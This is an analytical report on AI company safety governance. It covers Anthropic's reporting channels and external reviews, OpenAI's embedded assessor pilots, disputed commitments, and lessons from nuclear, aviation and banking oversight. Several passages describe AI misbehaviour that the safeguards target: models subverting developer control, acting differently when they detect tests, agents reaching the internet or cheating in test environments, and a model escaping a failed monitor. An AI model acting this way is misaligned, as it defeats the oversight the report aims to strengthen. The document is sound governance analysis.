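### Anthropic's reporting channels and outside reviews

Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help because someone who notices a problem often isn't sure that it breaks a rule. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (which bar people from criticizing an employer) to stop anyone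 from raising safety concerns publicly.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review's focus and doesn't require Anthropic to publish the results. Such a review could confirm that a Risk Report went to the board on time without testing whether the classifiers described in the report were running.

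Separate external reviews of the Risk Reports examine the company's judgment. A full review is compulsory when a report meets two conditions:

- it covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research;
- its redactions leave out so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions.

The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition. But the first condition depends on the company's own conclusion, and in August Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. A small change in this uncertain estimate could therefore help determine whether the company must submit to a review. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review regardless of these conditions, which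 is a valuable protection if the trustees are willing to use it.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and must understand how such tests can give misleading results. The reviewers, anyone above them in their organization, and the organization itself can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company.

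The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Such dependence is harder to avoid, because a reviewer who takes no money may still need the company's goodwill to get access again. METR left some unflattering claims out of its four-company report partly for this reason.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so their findings can arrive more than a month after the executives made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's, which would make the criticism much more useful.

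The reviews so far have mostly challenged Anthropic's reasoning and wording, not its overall conclusion. METR found the February report's conclusion about automated research poorly supported, and in August it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish both disagreements.

Under the policy, reviewers in a full review must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. The reviewers of the misalignment section in August did not have that freedom, because Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They worked only from the company's own report, so they could find a weak argument, but probably not a safeguard that the company wrongly believed was running.

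### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside testers traditionally received a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such arrangements going back to GPT-4. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues for putting evaluators inside the companies instead. Its case is much the same as that of Charnock and colleagues.

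In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
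| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

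The assessors can see much more than earlier testers could. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to models' unedited reasoning, records of past training and tests, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

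Transluce also states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

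OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, but the restriction on conversations weakens the procedural check most, because auditors often learn from employees that someone skipped a step. Few employees will describe a manager's shortcut if the company has to know about the conversation first. They can still use internal channels, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns and prohibits retaliation, but this may not persuade people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the danger of relying on such self-policing.

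When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, they first raise the matter with OpenAI's contact person and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee. This is a better route than most outside testers have had, even though the committee shares members with the company's board.

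The conflict rules mainly let OpenAI vet Transluce. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocol also covers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which typically restrict moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's independence is less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Declining the offer shows some independence, but the public should treat Goodfire's work more as help for OpenAI's researchers than as an audit.

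How much outsiders learn will depend on Apollo's publication rights. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the agreement.

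Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because a main reason for embedding assessors was that nobody outside the company can test those models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version, so its directors should see the unpublished results.

Assessors also sometimes have good reasons to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they become public. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* allows advance notice to developers for security holes that an attacker could exploit and the developer could repair, but treats most flaws in a model's behavior separately. OpenAI should make the same distinction, because a tendency to deceive may have no quick fix and a long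 delay would only keep users uninformed.

Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but the pilots are much shorter. None of the four has an announced focus on security controls and permissions for internal agents, which Charnock and colleagues included among the three areas to cover first. OpenAI plans to continue with at least Transluce in 2027, and that assessment will be a fairer test of Altman's promise than the first six weeks.

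### Missed and disputed commitments

Companies have already missed some of their commitments, and critics have accused them of missing others. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses from its first year under its policy. Three were the late evaluations, the incomplete elicitation and the missing safety buffer. Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, even though an update was arguably required. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

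Anthropic's admission is strong evidence that these four lapses happened, but it is much weaker evidence that no others did. Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses by rewriting the policy, and each change may have been sensible. Auditors should still judge a lapse against the rule in force at the time, because otherwise a company could clear its record by changing its policy afterwards.

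On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. It published the card about three weeks later, and critics said it lacked detail. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google had described the March version as experimental and said that it published documentation when a model became generally available. It answered the letter by saying it was meeting its public commitments.

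The delay is established, but whether it breached the Seoul commitments is debatable, because they call for transparency without setting a deadline. Google's distinction is still poor for safety purposes, because Google gave ordinary users access to the experimental version within days, and labelling it experimental didn't make it less capable.

OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document at least once a year. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI hadn't updated it since April 2025. The framework still doesn't reflect the company's restructuring or the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a deployment. In August, OpenAI promised an update, which is still outstanding. This doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped its review, because it promised only to review the framework and "potentially" update it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing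 the date and conclusions of its last review.

The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex is more serious because it concerns the law. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 and treated its hacking ability as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behavior for such a model, and that releasing it without them violated California's SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the rule as applying only to models that can also work autonomously over long periods, and said its tests and experts had found no such ability. But it admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

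Both sides agree that OpenAI didn't apply the safeguards, but they dispute whether the framework required them. No known public ruling has settled the question. A company that finds its own safety rule ambiguous should follow the stricter reading until it has rewritten the rule, especially when it can't measure the ability that the looser reading depends on.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Few people were better placed to know how the published reports compared with the evidence behind them, so an outside auditor should ask to interview Robinson and others who left recently. Robinson's criticism doesn't establish that any report was false or any rule broken.

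### Peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team spends roughly two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and reading records. Because the visitors run similar plants, they can notice a bad habit that breaks no written rule and would not affect the nuclear regulator's indicators.

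INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the result to the operator's chief executive. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes annual meetings at which the head of INPO showed the ratings to all the chief executives together. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among peers who knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A poor rating also raises insurance premiums.

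INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public so that staff will speak openly. As a result, people living near the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had no way to learn that INPO had criticized its management for years, with little effect. Peer pressure worked only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in March 1987, having learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. In early 1988, INPO told the owner's directors that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry, and the two top executives soon left.

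After the Chernobyl disaster, American companies and operators in other countries founded a similar body in 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It now aims to review each plant about every four years. Even expert reviewers can miss a danger if their instructions don't include it. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member, but before the 2011 accident the association's reviews largely left out preparation for severe accidents. The association has since added it.

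AI companies could copy the visiting teams and the private meeting with the chief executive, but they would struggle to staff the teams with one another's employees. A rival's researcher who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn highly valuable commercial secrets. Nonprofit assessors are a reasonable substitute, although they have less experience of running a frontier company. A company could also reduce the drawbacks of confidentiality by publishing the date, scope and overall rating of each visit while keeping the interviews private.

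### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor at Larch would start with records that the safety team didn't prepare.

| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Did every review that was due take place? | Computing bills, access records and permission changes, matched against dated review files |
| Were the safeguards running? | Original logs from every system, and a harmless test at a time the auditor chooses |
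| Did the limits stay the same? | Every dated version of the thresholds, definitions and lists of systems |
| Did the decision-makers hear the objections? | Drafts, comments and the exact documents that reached the chief executive |
| Did staff act on warnings? | All severe alerts, a random sample of minor ones, employees' reports, and interviews with people who have left |
| Did promised repairs work? | The repaired system itself, tested again |

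An auditor who starts with the company's list of reviews can check that each one is complete, but will never find a review that is missing. At Anthropic, an auditor who tested each platform on a list of protected platforms could have missed the contractor platforms, but would have found them by tracing payments to the contractors. At Larch, an auditor would have found the new cluster by checking the computing bill.

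The auditor usually needs to check only a sample of minor alerts. Suppose Larch's staff cleared 2,000 of them during the year, and the auditor rereads 60 chosen at random and finds no mistakes. At 95 percent confidence, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 percent (3/60), or 100 alerts. That may be acceptable when an agent cheated inside its own test environment, but not when one reached the internet, so the auditor should read every case of the second kind.

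An auditor can also check the company's judgment if the company writes down what it expects. Before a model finishes training, Larch could predict a range for each important test result, making the ranges wide enough that nine results in ten should fall inside them. If only 12 of 20 results do, when about 18 should, the company is overconfident, unless one unusual model caused most of the misses. The auditor should then ask which of Larch's current decisions depend on forecasts by the same people, and whether those decisions would change if the forecast ranges were twice as wide.

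## How far practice in other sectors carries over to AI companies

Anthropic reviews its risks about as often as nuclear operators report theirs. AI companies differ more from the older sectors in what they must do after a bad result and in who can make them do it. Most of the examples in this section are American.

| | Review interval | Main indicators | Who sees them | What a breach compels | Who checks from outside |
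|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Every three to six months at Anthropic; mainly before releases at Google | Dangerous-ability scores, behavior in tests, coverage of safeguards | Safety committees and executives; boards less regularly | What the company's own framework promises | Invited assessors; the EU's AI Office |
| Process plants | New hazard study at least every five years | Leaks, near misses, late maintenance | Plant managers; the public, for serious releases | An investigation after a serious release or near miss | Government inspectors; the Chemical Safety Board after accidents |
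| Nuclear power | Indicators every quarter; peer review about every two years | Unplanned shutdowns, inspection findings | Operators, the regulator and the public | Extra inspections, up to a shutdown | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission; INPO |
| Banks | Daily for trading risk; yearly stress tests for the largest | Possible losses against limits, capital | Risk officers, directors and supervisors | A return to the limit, or board approval to raise it | Supervisors and outside auditors |
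| Airlines | Continuous | Flight data, employees' reports | Safety staff; union and FAA representatives, for employees' reports | A correction; the FAA can ground aircraft | The FAA; the National Transportation Safety Board after accidents |

The table shows the rules, which people don't always follow. Silicon Valley Bank, for one, kept breaching its limits for years.

### Why the older sectors are worth copying

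Catastrophes are too rare for any sector to measure its risk by counting them. To confirm with 95 percent confidence that core damage occurs less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, a regulator would need 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident (by the rule of three, 3/30,000 = 1/10,000). The world's roughly 440 power reactors would take 68 years to accumulate that record. Nuclear operators therefore count unplanned shutdowns, refineries count small leaks, and airlines count steep descents, all of which happen more often than catastrophes. An AI company uses the same method when it counts its agents' attempts to reach the internet.

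All of these companies also lose money when they stop work. In *Invisible Risk*, Saarinen blames the 1986 Chernobyl disaster on design flaws, overconfident operators, organizational culture and political pressure, and sees the same factors in AI development. The comparison is weak evidence that an AI disaster is coming, because many organizations with overconfident staff and tight deadlines never have a disaster. It is a better argument for giving the power to stop work to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the schedule.

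AI companies can set up voluntary safety initiatives before a law requires them. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. But peer pressure failed at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant until the regulator intervened, so voluntary schemes probably work best when a regulator backs them.

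### Why AI may be different

Specialists who have tried to apply older sectors' risk calculations to AI are more doubtful that they carry over. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that established methods of calculating accident probabilities have "limited utility" for frontier AI. Those methods start with a list of ways the system can fail, which engineers can make fairly complete for a reactor but not for a model that can attempt almost any task on a computer.

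AI companies also have few accidents to check an indicator against. Jackson and colleagues found that incident records often lack detail about the AI's abilities, and that the AI's contribution is hard to determine. If five models exceed a company's limit for hacking ability and none contributes to a disaster, the true chance that such a model will do so could still be as high as 45 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/5), at 95 percent confidence), so the company would have very little evidence about whether it set the limit in the right place.

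Estimating the risk from its parts is also unreliable when the parts are not independent. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, multiplying them gives about a 3 percent chance that all five succeed (0.5^5). But if a single ability of the model determines whether all five succeed, the chance is 50 percent. Most current risk models assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

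Even a good risk estimate can quickly go out of date. In aviation or nuclear power, the argument that a system is safe largely holds until the next design change, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and those abilities keep changing. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* therefore recommends looking at sectors where risk changes fast, such as financial markets, instead of nuclear power. Banks are a good model for fast reporting, but they know they are looking for financial losses, while a new AI model may bring a danger that nobody was measuring.

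Designers also understand AI systems less well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation standards require flight-critical software to produce consistent outputs. A language model, by contrast, may respond differently to two wordings of the same request. Safety engineers begin by defining what belongs to the system and the conditions in which it will operate, and they usually concentrate on its intended use. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that this is hard to do for an agent that can find new tools and contact other agents. For example, a safety argument based on how OpenAI meant its hacking test to run would have described a different system from the one that broke into Hugging Face.

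Unlike a relief valve, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, include hidden abilities among the features that set AI apart from older high-risk industries. They add that some AI disasters could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them as airlines learned from crashes.

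Competition makes it harder to carry over practice from other sectors. A nuclear plant can close for a month without its rivals overtaking its technology, but an AI company that stops for a month may lose its technical lead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that OpenAI has described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Managers therefore have a strong reason to read an ambiguous indicator favorably.

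OpenAI accepts part of the argument against borrowing practices from other sectors. In its September 2026 guidelines, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is hard. The admission is credible because it concerns a weakness in OpenAI's own methods, but it also lowers the standard outsiders can expect the company to meet.

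Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, goes further, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover also argues that companies under heavy pressure to continue would carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". Westover would restrict AI research immediately, for example by barring companies from using models less than six months old for that research. This is a strong objection to using a safety case to decide whether a company may proceed, but a weaker objection to using one to look for mistakes, as long as somebody can still stop the work for other reasons.

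### What works without good data

The older sectors also started with little data. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The first large study of the probability of reactor accidents came out in 1975, nearly two decades after the first commercial reactors started. Its approach spread much further after the Three Mile Island accident four years later (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025). Early reactor designers made up for what they didn't know with wide safety margins, strong containment buildings and remote sites. AI companies can similarly isolate a model and restrict who uses it.

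This history supports starting with crude rules, but it gives less reason to expect that AI companies can improve them later. The older sectors got some of their best data from accidents, which is a poor way to learn about a technology whose first catastrophe could be global.

Some tests in other sectors don't require probabilities. Aircraft designers must show that an airliner can still climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, however unlikely that is. Bank supervisors make banks calculate whether they would survive a hypothetical recession. Larch, the invented AI company, could assume that its monitor has failed and that Larch R, its strongest internal model, is trying to escape, then test whether the network restrictions alone would contain it. But AI safeguards can share a weakness. If the monitor is a version of Larch R, whatever makes one fail may make the other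 fail too, so Larch should also test what happens when several safeguards fail together.

The car industry offers a precedent for AI models that behave better during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately and could have explained it, while an AI company may not know what its model has learned to detect. AI companies can still use a similar remedy by comparing test results with records of ordinary use.

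Rules about authority and records depend even less on understanding the technology. The US Navy created its SUBSAFE program after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy certifies a submarine only if there is verifiable evidence, such as test results and records of where materials came from, no matter who did the work or how well. *The Role of Risk Modeling* explains that the program doesn't accept probability estimates, because nobody can verify them.

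A similar rule would have barred Anthropic from running its contractor platforms for eleven months without logs proving that the classifiers were on. According to the journalist 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agents' work in reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use. Such records can prove that a safeguard was running, but not that it would stop a skilled attacker. AI companies have much weaker evidence for that than the Navy has that a sound weld keeps water out.

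*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites research on "high-reliability organizations", which sometimes achieve strong safety records despite unreliable technology because their staff actively manage its weaknesses. These organizations spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who decides. The paper also warns against treating culture as a component that a company can simply add.

Practices copied from other sectors can also become empty rituals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *high reliability orgs and ai companies* fears that ill-fitting practices will produce "symbolic ineffectual actions" and get people used to warning signs. Protected reporting could easily become an empty ritual if staff are afraid to use it. Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI fired, called the freedom to work with outside experts without fear "an essential safety mechanism". One of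 them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases program.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" from older industries without much of the method. In those industries, a safety case guides decisions from the start of design until the system is retired, while AI versions mostly argue, shortly before release, that tests found nothing wrong. Engineers don't consider an aircraft safe just because it didn't crash in tests. OpenAI's newer guidelines address part of this criticism by requiring a safety argument before training continues. Starting earlier won't close the whole gap, though, because a team training a model often doesn't know which design choice prevents which failure, whereas aircraft designers usually do.

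AI companies' written frameworks also suggest that governance practices are easier to borrow from other industries than methods of risk analysis. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for analyzing and evaluating risk. The median governance score was only 20 percent, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit, so most companies had not written down even the governance practices that a competitor had already adopted.

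These scores measure what companies have promised rather than what they do, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. But the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the fuller revised frameworks still sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. Companies could add both without any scientific advance.

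### Which practices transfer

The practices fall into three groups, according to how much they depend on predicting what a model will do.

| Practice | Where it comes from | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval without verifiable records | Submarines | Transfers now | An auditor can check the records without being able to explain the model |
| Limits that only the board can raise | Banks | Transfers now | Directors need to know only what the limit was and who wants to change it |
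| Written reasons for departing from a set response | Nuclear power | Transfers now | Managers can always explain a decision, even when the evidence is poor |
| Protection for staff who report mistakes | Airlines | Transfers now | Fear of punishment keeps people quiet in any industry |
| Counts of late repairs | Process plants | Transfers now | A missed deadline means much the same everywhere |
| Result bands with set responses | Nuclear power | Needs adapting | Models improve between reviews, so the bands must leave room for growth |
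| Tests that assume a failure | Aircraft design, banks | Needs adapting | AI safeguards may share a weakness and fail together |
| Trends in minor events | Airlines, process plants | Needs adapting | New models and better monitoring change what staff count |
| Visits by experts from rival companies | Nuclear power | Needs adapting | Visitors would learn trade secrets, so independent assessors have to replace them |
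| Safety cases used to find gaps | Nuclear power, aviation | Needs adapting | The argument has to change whenever the model, its tools or its uses change |
| Safety cases used as proof that a dangerous model is safe | Nuclear power, aviation | Lacks a foundation | Specialists haven't agreed on what evidence would be enough |
| A probability of catastrophe as the test for release | Nuclear power | Lacks a foundation | Nobody can list all the failures or check the estimate against past accidents |
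| Long-lasting approval of a fixed design | Aviation | Lacks a foundation | The approved system may soon have different abilities |

An outside power to block releases doesn't fit neatly into one group. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic has proposed testing modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a deployment. Governments can create the legal power now, as the EU has done. This power would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, because the same rule would bind every company in the market. But AI companies don't yet have a test as well established as the ones an aircraft has to pass, so officials would have to rely on judgment, which companies would dispute.

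Practices from other sectors that lack supporting evidence in AI today could gain it if companies shared better data. Jackson and colleagues report that inconsistent records make it hard to check risk models against past events. If every company recorded attempted escapes, disabled safeguards and hours of agent activity in the same way, analysts could test whether minor events tend to increase before a serious one, as airlines and refineries can already do with their own records.
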